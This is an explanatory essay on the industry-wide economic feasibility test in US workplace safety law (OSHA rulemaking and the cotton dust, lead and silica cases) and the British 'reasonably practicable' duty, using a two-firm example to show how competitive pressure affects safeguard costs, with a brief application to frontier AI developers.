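# Industry-wide economic feasibility in US workplace safety law, UK reasonable practicability, and competition among AI developers

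## Two ways to decide how much a safeguard may cost

Workplace safety law in the United States and Great Britain makes employers pay to protect people from harm, but neither country requires every precaution regardless of cost. An American regulator may impose a limit on a toxic substance if the industry as a whole can bear the cost, even if some firms will close as a result. This test is called economic feasibility. A British employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test, called reasonable practicability, is applied to one safeguard at one employer. Employers in both countries sometimes object that they could afford a safeguard only if their competitors had to buy it too, and that objection has a different effect under each test.

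### How OSHA makes a standard

Until 1970 the American states wrote most of the law on workplace accidents and illness. Congress changed that with the Occupational Safety and Health Act (the OSH Act), which created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inside the Department of Labor. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), the Act reaches almost any private employer with at least one employee, and it gives each of them two obligations. One is to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, under what lawyers call the general duty clause. The other is to obey the standards that OSHA issues. (Formally the Secretary of Labor issues them, so statutes and judges tend to write "the Secretary" where everyone else writes OSHA.)

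For a toxic substance, a standard usually centers on a permissible exposure limit (PEL), the highest average concentration OSHA allows in workplace air, normally over eight hours. Because the limit applies to an average, a worker under a PEL of 200 micrograms per cubic meter may spend two hours in air at 400 if the other six hours are at 100, for an average of 175. OSHA also adds other requirements, such as measuring the air, examining workers' health and posting warnings.

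Section 6 of the Act, reprinted in full in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, sets out the procedure. OSHA publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone interested then has 30 days to send written data or comments, file objections and ask for a public hearing. Sixty days after the comments close or the hearing ends, the Secretary is supposed to issue the rule or decide against one. Courts have not treated these deadlines as binding, and OSHA usually takes much longer.

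OSHA also does a good deal of work before it proposes a rule. Its *Rulemaking Process* lists requests for information, meetings with advisory committees and a separate round of consultation with small businesses. The comments can change a rule. In 2014 OSHA revised its requirements for vertical tandem lifts, in which a crane picks up shipping containers locked one on top of another, after a trade association pointed out that two of them were technologically infeasible.

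Infeasibility matters because of section 6(b)(5), Congress's instruction on standards for toxic materials and harmful physical agents. It requires the Secretary to use the best available evidence and choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no worker will suffer material harm to health or the ability to function, even with regular exposure to the hazard over a whole working life. Senators added the feasibility limit to this nearly absolute goal because they feared that the Secretary might otherwise have to demand perfect safety, and so close down any trade that carried some risk.

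Feasibility has a technological side and an economic side. A limit is technologically feasible if a typical firm can meet it in most of its operations, with equipment that exists or can be developed in time. Over the following decade, the courts had to work out what economic feasibility meant.

OSHA's rule on cotton dust illustrates this procedure. Breathing the dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. In *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court cited estimates that at least 35,000 working and retired cotton mill workers, 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. In 1974 the federal research institute for occupational health recommended a limit below 200 micrograms, and a textile union soon petitioned for 100. OSHA proposed 200 for the whole cotton industry in December 1976, took comments for 90 days, held hearings in three cities and compiled a record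 of about 105,000 pages. The final standard, issued in June 1978, set the PEL at 200 for making yarn, 750 for weaving and preparing yarn for weaving, and 500 for everything else. It gave employers four years to comply in full.

OSHA set the yarn limit at 200. It rejected the industry's request for 500 because it expected about 25% of workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis at that level, against 13% at 200. It accepted the remaining disease at 200 because it judged the union's proposed limit of 100 to be beyond the industry's technological capabilities.

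Anyone a standard may adversely affect has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. Under section 6(f), the court must accept OSHA's findings if "substantial evidence" in the whole record supports them, meaning evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the conclusion. A finding can pass this test even if the same evidence would also have supported the opposite finding.

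The arrangement was a compromise, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), a challenge to the asbestos standard. The Senate wanted an informal procedure, while the House wanted something closer to a trial, with substantial-evidence review at the end. Congress adopted the Senate's procedure and the House's standard of review. This made the judges' job awkward, because some of what OSHA decides is not a finding of fact. The Secretary had to set a limit for asbestos dust without reliable data on how each concentration would affect health. For choices like that, the court required the Secretary to give reasons, not proof. A forecast that an industry will survive a future cost probably rests partly on evidence and partly on a prediction that no record can settle.

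Once a standard is in force, a single employer has little room to argue that it cannot afford to comply. An employer can apply for a temporary variance, which postpones compliance, if it cannot get the staff, equipment or building work in time. But the House and Senate negotiators who agreed on this provision wrote in their report that economic hardship should not count as a reason to grant one. Congress made loans available to small businesses instead.

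### The British duty

Four years later, Parliament took a different approach in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which is still the main workplace safety statute in Great Britain. The Act opens with general duties rather than exposure limits. Section 2 requires every employer to secure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes providing safe machinery and ways of working, safe handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, and safe premises. Section 3 extends the duty to non-employees whom the employer's activities may put at risk, such as a factory's neighbors. The person or company that owes the duty is called the duty holder.

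An employer owes this duty even if no official has written about the hazard. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, explains the consequences to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). Inspectors can set goals and let duty holders choose how to meet them. In most cases, they compare what the employer does with recognized good practice for that kind of work. Where no good practice exists, as may happen with a new technology, they work from first principles and weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it further.

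The test is deliberately weighted toward safety. HSE presumes that the duty holder will take the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The employer also bears the burden of proof. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer on trial for breaching the duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

### Where the limit falls

"Feasible" and "reasonably practicable" differ at least as much in whom they restrain as in how strict they are. "To the extent feasible" limits a regulator writing one rule for many firms. OSHA has to consider cost for all of those firms together before the rule exists, and it has to defend its answer in court. A mill owner who thinks a PEL of 200 ruinous can say so in the comments or join the lawsuit, but if the standard survives, it binds that mill and its competitors alike. "So far as is reasonably practicable"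 limits a duty that each firm already owes. The question of cost comes up for one duty holder at a time, perhaps when an inspector calls or after someone has been hurt, and the employer has to defend the answer.

Each system has some features of the other. The American general duty clause somewhat resembles the British approach, because it applies where OSHA has no standard for the hazard and a case under it concerns one employer. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the government must prove, among other things, that there was a feasible way to remove or materially reduce the hazard, whereas a British defendant must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Britain also has many sets of detailed regulations alongside the 1974 Act, though a good number of them use the phrase "reasonably practicable" too.

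### Why a firm may refuse to pay alone

Suppose two firms sell similar products and each earns 10. A safeguard costs 2. A firm that buys it while its rival does not must charge more or deliver later, and so loses another 3 in sales to the rival. One firm's earnings then depend on both firms' choices:

| | Rival does not pay | Rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not pay | 10 | 13 |
| Firm pays | 5 | 8 |

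If the rival does not pay for the safeguard, paying reduces the firm's earnings from 10 to 5. If the rival does pay, the firm earns 13 by not paying and 8 by paying. Paying leaves the firm 5 worse off in either case, so it has no reason to pay, and neither does the rival. The safeguard itself accounts for 2 of that 5. The other 3 is competitive pressure, the loss a firm expects if it takes on the expense or delay of a safeguard and its rivals do not.

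If a rule requires both firms to have the safeguard, neither can take sales from the other by going without it. The loss of 3 from lost sales disappears, and each firm earns 8. The safeguard then costs each firm 2 instead of 5, although the equipment is the same.

The safeguard still costs each firm 2 under a common rule, so on earnings alone both would prefer no rule, since 10 is more than 8. They would want the rule only if they put some value on the safeguard. Say the managers think it is worth 4, because sick workers quit and sue, or because they do not want to make people ill. Acting alone, they would give up 5 to get 4, so they refuse. Under a common rule they give up 2 to get 4, so they should welcome it. The same holds for any value between 2 and 5. A firm that values the safeguard at less than 2 would not want it even under a common rule, but it also has reason to blame its competitors,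 and to outsiders its complaint sounds the same as that of a firm that would welcome the rule.

Congress recognized this problem in 1970. The Senate committee wrote in its report on the OSH Act, a report the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, that careless employers too often undercut careful ones. It added that many firms, especially smaller ones, could not make the necessary investment and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so".

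The example is simplified. Two firms that face the same cost may both raise their prices, so customers would bear part of the 2. A third firm that the rule does not cover could bring back some of the 3. But the example is enough to distinguish two claims that employers tend to treat as one, the claim that a safeguard is too expensive and the claim that it is too expensive while others do without it.

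When a firm makes the second claim under the US test, most of the 3 ought to drop out before anyone decides what the industry can afford, because OSHA estimates the cost of a rule that will bind the firm's rivals too. In Britain each employer answers for itself, and it is less clear whether sales lost to a rival count alongside money, time and trouble. The rival owes the same duty, but perhaps nobody has enforced it yet.

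Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face this question because they compete closely and a safeguard such as longer testing before release can slow them down as well as cost them money. Some of them have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account, so a version of the plea already affects which safeguards they keep.

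## How US courts came to judge cost for a whole industry

The OSH Act requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", but Congress did not say whether the limit should be what each employer, the typical employer or the whole industry could afford. Between 1974 and 1981, US courts settled on the industry. A Senate committee had already given the best reason for that choice in 1970.

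That reason was the committee's remark, quoted earlier, that many firms could not pay for safety and still compete unless their rivals had to pay too. The Supreme Court repeated the remark in note 38 of its cotton dust opinion, taking it to mean that Congress did not want employers to gain an advantage by declining to invest in safety. If the committee was right, a firm's accounts before a rule exists are a poor guide to what it could afford once the rule binds everyone. If an official asked one of the two firms in the earlier example whether it could afford the safeguard, the firm would answer based on the 5 it would lose by paying alone, not the 2 it would lose if both had to pay.

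If a regulator exempts firms that say they can't afford a safeguard, every firm has a reason to look poor. In the same example, suppose a rule orders both firms to buy the safeguard, but one persuades the regulator to exempt it. The exempt firm now earns 13, more than the 10 it earned before the rule, while the firm that complies earns 5. The complying firm really is poorer now, so it has a better case for an exemption too.

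The committee's passage does not settle the meaning of "feasible" by itself, because the committee was explaining why the country needed a safety law, not defining the word. The committee also offered small firms more hope than the courts later did. It implied that firms that could not survive the cost alone would survive it if their competitors bore it too. That is true of some firms, but probably not of one with old machinery and thin profits, for which even the 2 may be too much.

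The Senate speeches that the Court quoted also fit an industry-wide reading, though less directly. Senators added the feasibility limit because they feared for whole trades. Senator Dominick, who voiced this fear most strongly, also worried about small firms, but he looked to the government loans, not a lighter standard, "to get them over the hump". Senator Yarborough, a cosponsor of the bill, expected producers to pass the costs on in the price of consumer goods, which is easier when they all face the same costs.

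### Asbestos and the firm that lagged

Economic feasibility entered the case law as a justification for giving employers more time to comply. In 1972 the Secretary cut the limit for asbestos dust from five fibers per milliliter of air to two, but gave employers until July 1976 to meet it. The federal research institute for occupational health had recommended July 1974. Unions sued in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), arguing among other things that the Secretary had no right to consider employers' economic problems when choosing the date.

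The D.C. Circuit agreed with the Secretary on that point. Judge McGowan wrote that a prohibitively expensive standard is not "feasible" in the ordinary sense of the word, and that Congress did not appear to have intended to protect employees by putting their employers out of business. His next paragraph limited this principle, which would otherwise have given every struggling firm a defense. A standard could be feasible even if it burdened employers and cut their profits. It would also be consistent with the Act even if it caused the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its industry in protecting workers and so could not afford to catch up as fast as the others.

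A firm that has put off buying ventilation for twenty years has kept money that its rivals spent and now has the largest bill, so its inability to pay is partly its own doing. If the regulator based its requirements on what each firm could afford, the firms that had done the least would get the most relief.

The effects that McGowan said could make a standard infeasible all concern the industry as a whole. The more widely firms would suffer, the more pressing the problem becomes. If only a few leading firms could make the changes quickly, the Secretary might have to allow more time to keep the industry from becoming concentrated in fewer firms. The Secretary could also consider whether the industry would lose out to imports or substitute products. McGowan called these examples tentative, but later judges built on them. They imply that closures matter because of their effect on competition,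 and that the owner's loss is not in itself a reason to hold back a standard.

The court's ruling on the timetable also helps explain what counts as an industry. The Secretary had set one date for every employer that used asbestos. Experts had suggested that asbestos cement plants could comply almost immediately and insulation work within about two years, while textile plants would need longer. The court did not require separate dates for employers within an industry, because it could not tell from the record whether such a scheme would be practicable. But it told the Secretary to explain or reconsider the single date across industries. The court reasoned that employers in one industry would have no grounds to complain about another's easier schedule unless the two industries competed. On this reasoning, the firms to group together are those that can take sales from each other, because a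 lighter rule for one would hurt the others.

### Power presses and the marginal firm

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard a more extreme argument the next year in *AFL-CIO v. Brennan* (1975). A mechanical power press cuts or shapes metal with a die, and an operator who feeds it by hand can lose fingers. Partly because of cost, OSHA had revoked its "no hands in dies" rule, which was meant to keep hands out of the danger zone altogether. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, argued that cost was irrelevant and that if the rule eliminated some businesses and jobs, Congress had intended that.

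The judges would not read the Act that way. The most certain way to eliminate industrial hazards, they observed, is to eliminate industry, and Congress had set out to improve working conditions. They adopted McGowan's reasoning and put their own limit on it. Congress had expected some businesses to close, but the court would not assume that Congress wanted the Secretary to ignore "massive economic dislocation". (Later opinions often shorten this to "massive dislocation".)

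They also gave the practical reason that employers facing ruin would probably evade a rule they could not afford, and no agency could enforce a rule that most of an industry ignored. This argument supports an industry-wide limit in particular, because an agency can deal with one firm that cannot afford to comply, but a thousand such firms can make the rule ineffective.

The Third Circuit also changed the description of the firm that the law will let fail, without remarking on the change. McGowan had written about an employer that lagged behind, whereas the Third Circuit wrote about businesses too marginal in efficiency or productivity to follow otherwise universally feasible standards. A marginal firm need not have neglected anyone and may just be small or have an old building. The argument about rewarding neglect does not apply to that firm, so its closure needs some other justification.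 One possible answer is that a regulator would struggle to tell the two kinds of firm apart, since both have low profits and face large compliance costs. Another is that an excused firm would take sales from its rivals whatever the reason for its low profits. These are decent arguments, but accepting them means making a blameless employer bear a loss for the sake of a workable rule, and neither court said so openly.

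OSHA still lost part of the case. Evidence suggested that automatic feeding would not work for up to 47% of power press operations, and OSHA had treated this as a reason to abandon the rule everywhere. The court sent the matter back for OSHA to explain more fully why it had not kept the rule where it would work, or relied on variances (individual permissions to depart from a standard) for the difficult operations.

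### Lead and the two things OSHA must prove

The fullest account of the industry-wide test is in the D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981). OSHA had cut the permissible exposure limit for lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. At least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries were breathing lead at work, and OSHA gave those industries between one and ten years to reach its limits without relying on respirators. Unions argued that the standard was too weak, while employers challenged nearly all of it. Chief Judge Wright complained that Congress had given almost no guidance on feasibility beyond the word itself.

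The judges first had to deal with a circular argument. Earlier OSHA standards, including the one for cotton dust, required employers to use engineering controls such as ventilation except where these were not feasible. It was hard to see how such a standard could ever be infeasible, since it required only what was feasible. OSHA had left the exception out of the corresponding part of the lead standard, so the Lead Industries Association concluded that OSHA had to prove that every workplace in every industry could comply.

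The court avoided both extremes by dividing the question between two stages. The first comes soon after OSHA issues the standard, when someone challenges it in court. At that point OSHA has to prove feasibility in a general way:

- **Technology.** OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the PEL in most of its operations. It may rely on an idea that engineers can reasonably expect to refine and distribute before the deadline.
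- **Cost.** OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of what compliance will cost and show that the expense is unlikely to endanger the industry's "existence or competitive structure". A standard can pass even if it means disaster for some marginal firms.

OSHA must also show that the new equipment would reduce exposure significantly even if it fell short of the permissible exposure limit (PEL), so that firms do not spend heavily on equipment that makes little difference to exposure.

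If OSHA succeeds, the court will presume that the industry can meet the limit without respirators. Later, in the second stage, a particular employer that says it cannot comply has to overcome this presumption. The presumption is weaker for any operation where OSHA had little evidence or had conceded that workers would need respirators.

This arrangement is a large part of why the test tolerates error. The court did not require OSHA to prove that all firms could comply at all times and in all jobs, partly because employers would have later chances to show that OSHA had been wrong. The test is therefore fair to individual firms only if they can succeed in practice when they use those chances.

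"Existence" and "competitive structure" also concern different harms. Under a costly standard, somebody could still make batteries even if most battery makers disappeared. The court said judges should look for a threat to competitive stability or a risk of undue concentration. It also thought OSHA could prevent some of this damage by giving firms reasonable time to comply and setting the same deadline for competing segments of an industry.

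OSHA has to satisfy the test for each industry, even when it sets a single PEL for all of them. The court upheld most of the lead standard but sent the question of feasibility back to OSHA for a number of industries. Six of those industries challenged OSHA's new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) was still considering their challenges more than a decade after OSHA issued the standard.

### Cotton dust and note 55

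These decisions all came from lower courts. The Supreme Court had not yet decided whether OSHA also had to show that a standard was worth its cost. In the cotton dust case, the textile industry argued that a standard's costs must bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. Five justices rejected this argument and three dissented.

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, used the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". He concluded that Congress had already decided how to balance costs against benefits. It had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protection unachievable, and OSHA could not strike a different balance. He pointed to other laws in which Congress had explicitly asked for a comparison, such as the Flood Control Act of 1936, which authorized projects if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs.

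Brennan illustrated the difference with two limits for cotton dust. Suppose a comparison of costs and benefits favored a limit of 1,000 micrograms, but the industry could achieve 500. If the limit had to pass both tests, OSHA would have to choose 1,000, and "to the extent feasible" would have no effect. Under the opinion, OSHA must still be dealing with a significant risk, and it might not be able to require five respirators, however affordable, where one would protect the worker equally well.

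After the Court ruled out cost-benefit analysis, cost could still limit a toxic substance standard if someone could not afford to comply. The justices accepted OSHA's finding that some marginal employers might shut down but that the cotton industry as a whole was not under threat. They did not explain at length why they judged affordability for the whole industry, and they had little need to, because the textile manufacturers had themselves asked about the industry.

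That question was whether OSHA could call a standard economically feasible merely because it would not put the industry out of business. In note 55, the Court explained why it did not have to answer. OSHA had concluded that the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long run, and the justices said that interpreting such a standard as feasible was consistent with the plain meaning of the word. They therefore did not decide whether a standard that threatened an industry's long-term profitability and competitiveness could be feasible too.

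Suppose an industry normally earns a 4% return on investment. Under the cotton dust decision, a standard that cuts the return to 3% and leaves the industry healthy is feasible. A stricter standard might cut the return to zero for years, although most of the mills would keep running. Complying with it is literally "capable of being done", so a union could argue that OSHA must adopt it. The industry would answer that investors will not keep replacing machinery that earns nothing. After 1981, each side could cite part of the Court's opinion.

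The Court did recognize a limit on costs. Elsewhere in the opinion, it said that an economically infeasible standard would not be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" under the Act, and it quoted McGowan's remark about putting employers out of business. But the justices did not say how high the limit is, so OSHA and the industries it regulates have had to rely on the courts of appeals to define it.

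In note 55, "competitiveness" refers to the competitiveness of the industry as a whole. A mill owner's complaint about being undercut by a rival mill concerns a single firm, and a common standard requires both mills to meet the same limit. The complaint affects the industry-wide question only if so many mills would close that the remaining ones would face much less competition.

### What one firm can still plead

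After a court upholds a standard, a firm that cannot meet it has a few ways to ask for relief. If these let the firm argue that it could not afford to comply, the feasibility test would be much less industry-wide than it appears.

Variances do not allow this. A permanent variance is available only to an employer whose workplace is already as safe as the standard would make it, so it permits a different method but not a lower level of protection. A temporary variance only postpones compliance, for up to a year, and OSHA can renew it twice. Temporary variances came from the same bargain as the negotiators' rule against considering economic hardship, mentioned earlier. The House accepted the Senate's wording on toxic substances, and the Senate accepted the House's provision for temporary variances.

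An employer can also wait for OSHA to issue a citation, the formal notice of a violation, and then argue that compliance was infeasible. The D.C. Circuit described several versions of this defense in the lead case. A firm may show that the technology does not work for a particular operation. OSHA had conceded, for instance, that some maintenance work in lead smelters would require respirators. A firm that wins on this ground must still reduce exposure as far as its controls allow and give workers respirators to make up the difference.

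The court's list of defenses based on cost is narrower. An employer may use its own experience to prove that no employer could afford to meet the standard, or that "its own demise would wreck the competitive structure of the industry". It can also ask OSHA to revise the standard, although OSHA may be slow to respond. The court did not list the defense that a struggling firm would most like to use, that it cannot pay although others can. A firm can use its accounts as evidence, but only to support a conclusion about the industry.

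### Older standards and the firm's own accounts

Judges and officials have considered a single firm's finances in another group of cases. Section 6(a) of the Act let OSHA adopt existing federal and private standards in its first two years without the usual comments and hearings. OSHA adopted its original limits for noise and many air contaminants, including silica dust, this way. These rules require an employer to use "feasible" controls, but OSHA did not compile a record that could support a finding about each industry. When an employer contested a citation, the parties therefore had to argue feasibility with almost no earlier findings to rely on.

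The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to citations, twice changed its test for whether controls were economically feasible. In 1976 it decided that the noise standard required a comparison of costs and benefits. The Sixth Circuit adopted a similar approach in *RMI Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (1979). After the cotton dust decision, the Commission abandoned the comparison in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), a case about one blacksmith in a noisy shipyard. It held that controls were infeasible if their cost would seriously jeopardize the cited employer's own long-term profitability and competitiveness. The Commission made an exception for an employer that could not pay because it had lagged behind its industry, and it put the burden of proof on the government.

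The Commission had borrowed this wording from the cotton dust case but replaced the industry with a single employer, and that change could allow an employer to count competitive pressure again. If every shipyard in a region has neglected noise and an inspector cites one of them, that yard has not lagged behind the others, so the exception does not apply. The yard can argue that mufflers and quieter equipment would make it less competitive, because its rivals have not bought them and no one has yet cited the rivals. In the two-firm example, the yard could once more count the whole 5, even though the noise standard binds every yard.

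The Commission soon abandoned this approach. In 1984 it returned to comparing costs and benefits for the noise standard, after the Ninth Circuit read the cotton dust decision as limited to standards issued under section 6(b)(5). An employer could then object to the cost of the controls, and the government would have to show that their benefit justified that cost compared with other ways of protecting workers.

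OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company*, decided in 1991, shows how far a court might go to protect one firm. In 1980 an inspector found three workers at a Texas foundry breathing too much silica dust. An engineer proposed either a new system for handling sand or a cheaper one that only improved ventilation. When the case reached the Fifth Circuit in 1986, the government had produced only one year of figures for the foundry's income and profit. The judges said they were concerned about the three workers, out of about 250, but were "unwilling to risk putting Smith Steel out of business" without knowing whether it could survive the expense. If it could not, the foundry could use respirators instead.

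The Fifth Circuit wanted to know whether the cost might ruin one foundry. It is hard to imagine the judges in the lead case asking this, since they had accepted disaster for some marginal firms. The Fifth Circuit must have asked partly because nobody had first shown what foundries in general could afford.

The Commission still upheld the citation, eleven years after the inspection. The government had obtained the foundry's financial results for ten years, including two of heavy losses, and the Commission found that the foundry could afford the controls. The more expensive system would cost about $74,000 a year before any savings on wages. The Commission put the foundry's average profit at roughly $250,000 a year, although the figures in its decision average closer to $200,000. Smith Steel had offered no evidence that the controls would bankrupt it. The Commission stressed that it was answering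 only the question the Fifth Circuit had sent back, and it left open what the general test should be under the air contaminants standard.

Other employers have also found infeasibility hard to prove. In *Turnbull Metal Products, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1999), the Fifth Circuit upheld a judge's rejection of the defense in one sentence. But even a failed defense can help a firm by delaying the expense. Smith Steel contested its citation through most of the 1980s, and a rival that had bought ventilation in 1980 would have been paying for it all that time.

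Firm-by-firm judgment of cost survives in American law, mainly where OSHA enforces an old standard that it adopted without studying what each industry could afford. Once OSHA has proved under section 6(b)(5) that a standard is feasible for an industry, a firm gains very little by showing that it can't afford to comply.

### When one firm is a large part of the industry

The exception is a firm so large that its failure would change the industry. The cotton industry's main trade association represented about 175 companies, and probably none of them could have claimed that its closure would leave the others without serious competition. In an industry of three firms, any of them could make that claim. Its accounts would then matter a great deal because of the effect on competition, whether or not it had tried to comply.

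McGowan had noted a version of this problem in a footnote to the asbestos decision. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit had considered federal limits on car exhaust, when three companies dominated American car manufacturing. The court thought the economy depended so heavily on each company that any of them could probably get the limits relaxed if it failed to meet them. But the other two might already have fitted their cars with control devices that made the cars less efficient to run, so the company that had made the least progress would have the more attractive cars. The court considered this a good reason to make sure that all the major producers could comply before the limits took effect.

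In an industry like that, a regulator cannot judge the whole without judging each large firm. Under the asbestos decision, the Act can tolerate the failure of a firm that has lagged, but the Secretary may also try to prevent an industry from becoming more concentrated. These two concerns conflict when the laggard is one of only three firms, because its failure would increase concentration. Neither the asbestos case nor the lead case settles which concern should prevail. A regulator might reply that a bankrupt company's factories would not necessarily close, since a new owner could run them in compliance. If no such buyer is likely, the regulator can wait until every large firm is ready, but then workers at the other firms go without the protection until the slowest firm is ready.

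## How OSHA shows that an industry can bear the cost

Most industries that OSHA regulates have many more than three firms, and OSHA does not go through each firm's accounts. It works out what a rule would cost a typical plant, adds up the cost for the industry and compares the total with what the industry sells and earns. The D.C. Circuit (1991) described the method when it reviewed the lead standard for a second time. OSHA takes roughly five steps:

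1. It defines the industry, often with the government's Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a system of numbered codes that groups businesses by what they make.
2. It estimates what the industry would have to spend to comply.
3. It converts that spending into an annual cost and compares it with annual revenue and profit.
4. It judges how much of the cost firms could recover by charging customers more, which economists call cost pass-through.
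5. It predicts how many firms would close and whether the rest would still compete.

The estimate leaves out the sales a firm would lose if it alone complied, because the rule will bind every firm in the industry. A firm can still lose sales to producers that the rule does not cover, such as importers, and OSHA considers those losses at the fourth step.

### Costs, prices and profits

OSHA usually starts from cost estimates by consultants or the industry and removes costs that the new rule would not cause. For battery plants, two consultants put the cost of new equipment at $345 million and about $308 million. OSHA cut these estimates to between $205 million and $230 million, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in the first lead case. The consultants had included equipment that plants already owned, controls on outdoor pollution and the cost of meeting the old lead limit. OSHA excludes that last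 cost even for plants that have never met the old limit and would still have to pay it.

Some of the evidence for these estimates is thin. Ventilation was the largest expense for foundries. OSHA assumed that small foundries could install it for $7 per cubic foot of air moved each minute, less than half the $15 it assumed for large ones. It based the lower figure on an expert's testimony that small foundries need less ductwork and on one supplier's quote of $6.91. The foundries' trade association objected that small buildings might need structural changes, but it offered no figures of its own, and the court accepted OSHA's.

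OSHA next calculates the annual cost. For its proposed silica rule, it spread one-time expenses over ten years at an interest rate of 7%, so an expense of $1 million counted as about $142,000 a year.

OSHA then compares the annual cost with sales to see how much prices would have to rise for firms to keep their current profits. If firms cannot raise prices, it compares the cost with profits instead. If an industry sells $100 million of goods a year and makes $4 million in profit, a price increase of about 1% would cover a rule that costs $1 million a year. Without any price increase, the same rule would reduce the industry's profit by a quarter, so the result depends heavily on the fourth step.

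Battery makers could probably pass on the cost of the lead standard, because car owners have to replace a dead battery, nothing else will start the car, and there were few imports. One consultant expected the standard to cost makers 74 cents per battery and, after markups, to add $1.75 to the retail price. Copper recyclers could not pass on their costs, because they sold into a world market where newly mined copper was a perfect substitute. A recycler that charged more would have lost its customers even if every American recycler had done the same.

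Lead recyclers fell in between, because the price of lead depended on the companies that smelted it from ore. OSHA predicted that those companies would raise their prices by at least a cent a pound to cover their own compliance costs. The recyclers could then charge more too, although rebuilding their plants with cleaner furnaces could cost them 1.3 cents a pound. They also had only five years to meet the final limit, while the ore smelters had ten. The court thought the recyclers might remain at some disadvantage but accepted OSHA's view that this would not be fatal.

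Compliance costs can also vary widely within an industry. Among makers of lead chemicals, OSHA expected an older plant to spend about $200,000 a year, while a modern plant that shipped everything in bulk would spend nothing. It forecast that profit would fall from 4.9% of sales to 2.5% at older plants, but only to 4.5% at modern plants that had compliance costs. An older plant could hardly raise its prices to recover the difference if its modern rivals had no reason to raise theirs. A common rule therefore leaves some competitive pressure on firms that must spend more than their rivals to comply.

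### The screening levels and the silica rule

In later rules, OSHA has first checked whether a rule's annual cost is below about 1% of an industry's revenue and 10% of its profit. If it is, OSHA generally presumes that the industry can afford the rule. OSHA chose these thresholds itself, and they are not in the OSH Act. If the cost exceeds either threshold, OSHA looks more closely at whether the industry's customers would pay more, its foreign competition and its financial health, and may still find the rule feasible.

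The profit level is the stricter of the two for any industry that keeps less than 10% of its revenue as profit. In the example above, 1% of revenue is $1 million, but 10% of profit is only $400,000. If an annual cost of 10% of profit came entirely from a one-time expense spread over ten years at 7%, that expense would be about 70% of one year's profit. An average firm could pay that from one year's earnings, but a firm that earned much less than average could not.

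OSHA applied its method to an unusually varied set of employers when it issued its silica rule in 2016. Silica dust comes from cutting or crushing rock, sand, concrete and brick, and it scars the lungs. The rule set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, down from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. In its proposal, OSHA had estimated that the rule would cost about $658 million a year, including $511 million in construction.

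According to the American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*, the rule affected more than 650,000 businesses and government bodies, about 89% of which had fewer than 20 employees. OSHA checks costs for small businesses separately, using thresholds of 1% of revenue and 5% of profit. Small firms' costs exceeded the revenue threshold in one industry and the profit threshold in 15. Because OSHA could not certify that the rule would spare small businesses a significant burden, it had to publish an analysis of the effects on them, a requirement separate from the feasibility test.

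In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected employers' challenges to OSHA's finding of economic feasibility for foundries, construction and hydraulic fracturing, which uses large amounts of sand to extract oil and gas. Under the substantial-evidence standard, OSHA had to identify its evidence, state its assumptions and explain why it rejected significant evidence on the other side. Construction firms had until June 2017 to comply, foundries until June 2018 and hydraulic fracturing firms until June 2021. A later deadline gives firms more years of earnings to pay for equipment, though it does not lower the price.

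### Cotton dust and the estimate four times as large

OSHA had two estimates of what it would cost textile mills to limit cotton dust with ventilation and other engineering controls. The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), an OSHA contractor, estimated $1.1 billion. Two employees of companies that made dust-control equipment estimated $543 million on the industry's behalf. OSHA chose the industry's figure and added about $114 million for medical checks, air monitoring, waste processing and cottonseed processing, for a total of $656.5 million.

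OSHA had several reasons to think RTI's figure was too high. RTI had included controls for machines that gave off no cotton dust because they handled only synthetic fibers, which alone could have inflated the estimate by 30%. It had also assumed that no mill had reduced its dust below the old limit, although some had already met the new one.

The industry's estimate had the opposite problem because it assumed looser limits than OSHA finally set, including 500 micrograms instead of 200 for some stages of making yarn. OSHA admitted this but thought that other errors made the estimate too high. The mills answered that only a remarkable coincidence would make the two kinds of error cancel out. The Supreme Court agreed that an estimate for the actual standard would have been better. But the equipment makers had kept their data confidential, and one of them told the hearing, "You can only take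 my word for the figures." The Act requires OSHA to use the best available evidence, and the justices did not fault OSHA for lacking evidence that the industry had withheld.

OSHA also had a large margin for error. RTI had studied the effects of applying a limit of 200 micrograms to every part of the industry, at a cost of $2.7 billion. It found nothing to indicate that this would seriously threaten the industry as a whole. The Court reasoned that an industry that could survive that cost could also survive one of $656.5 million.

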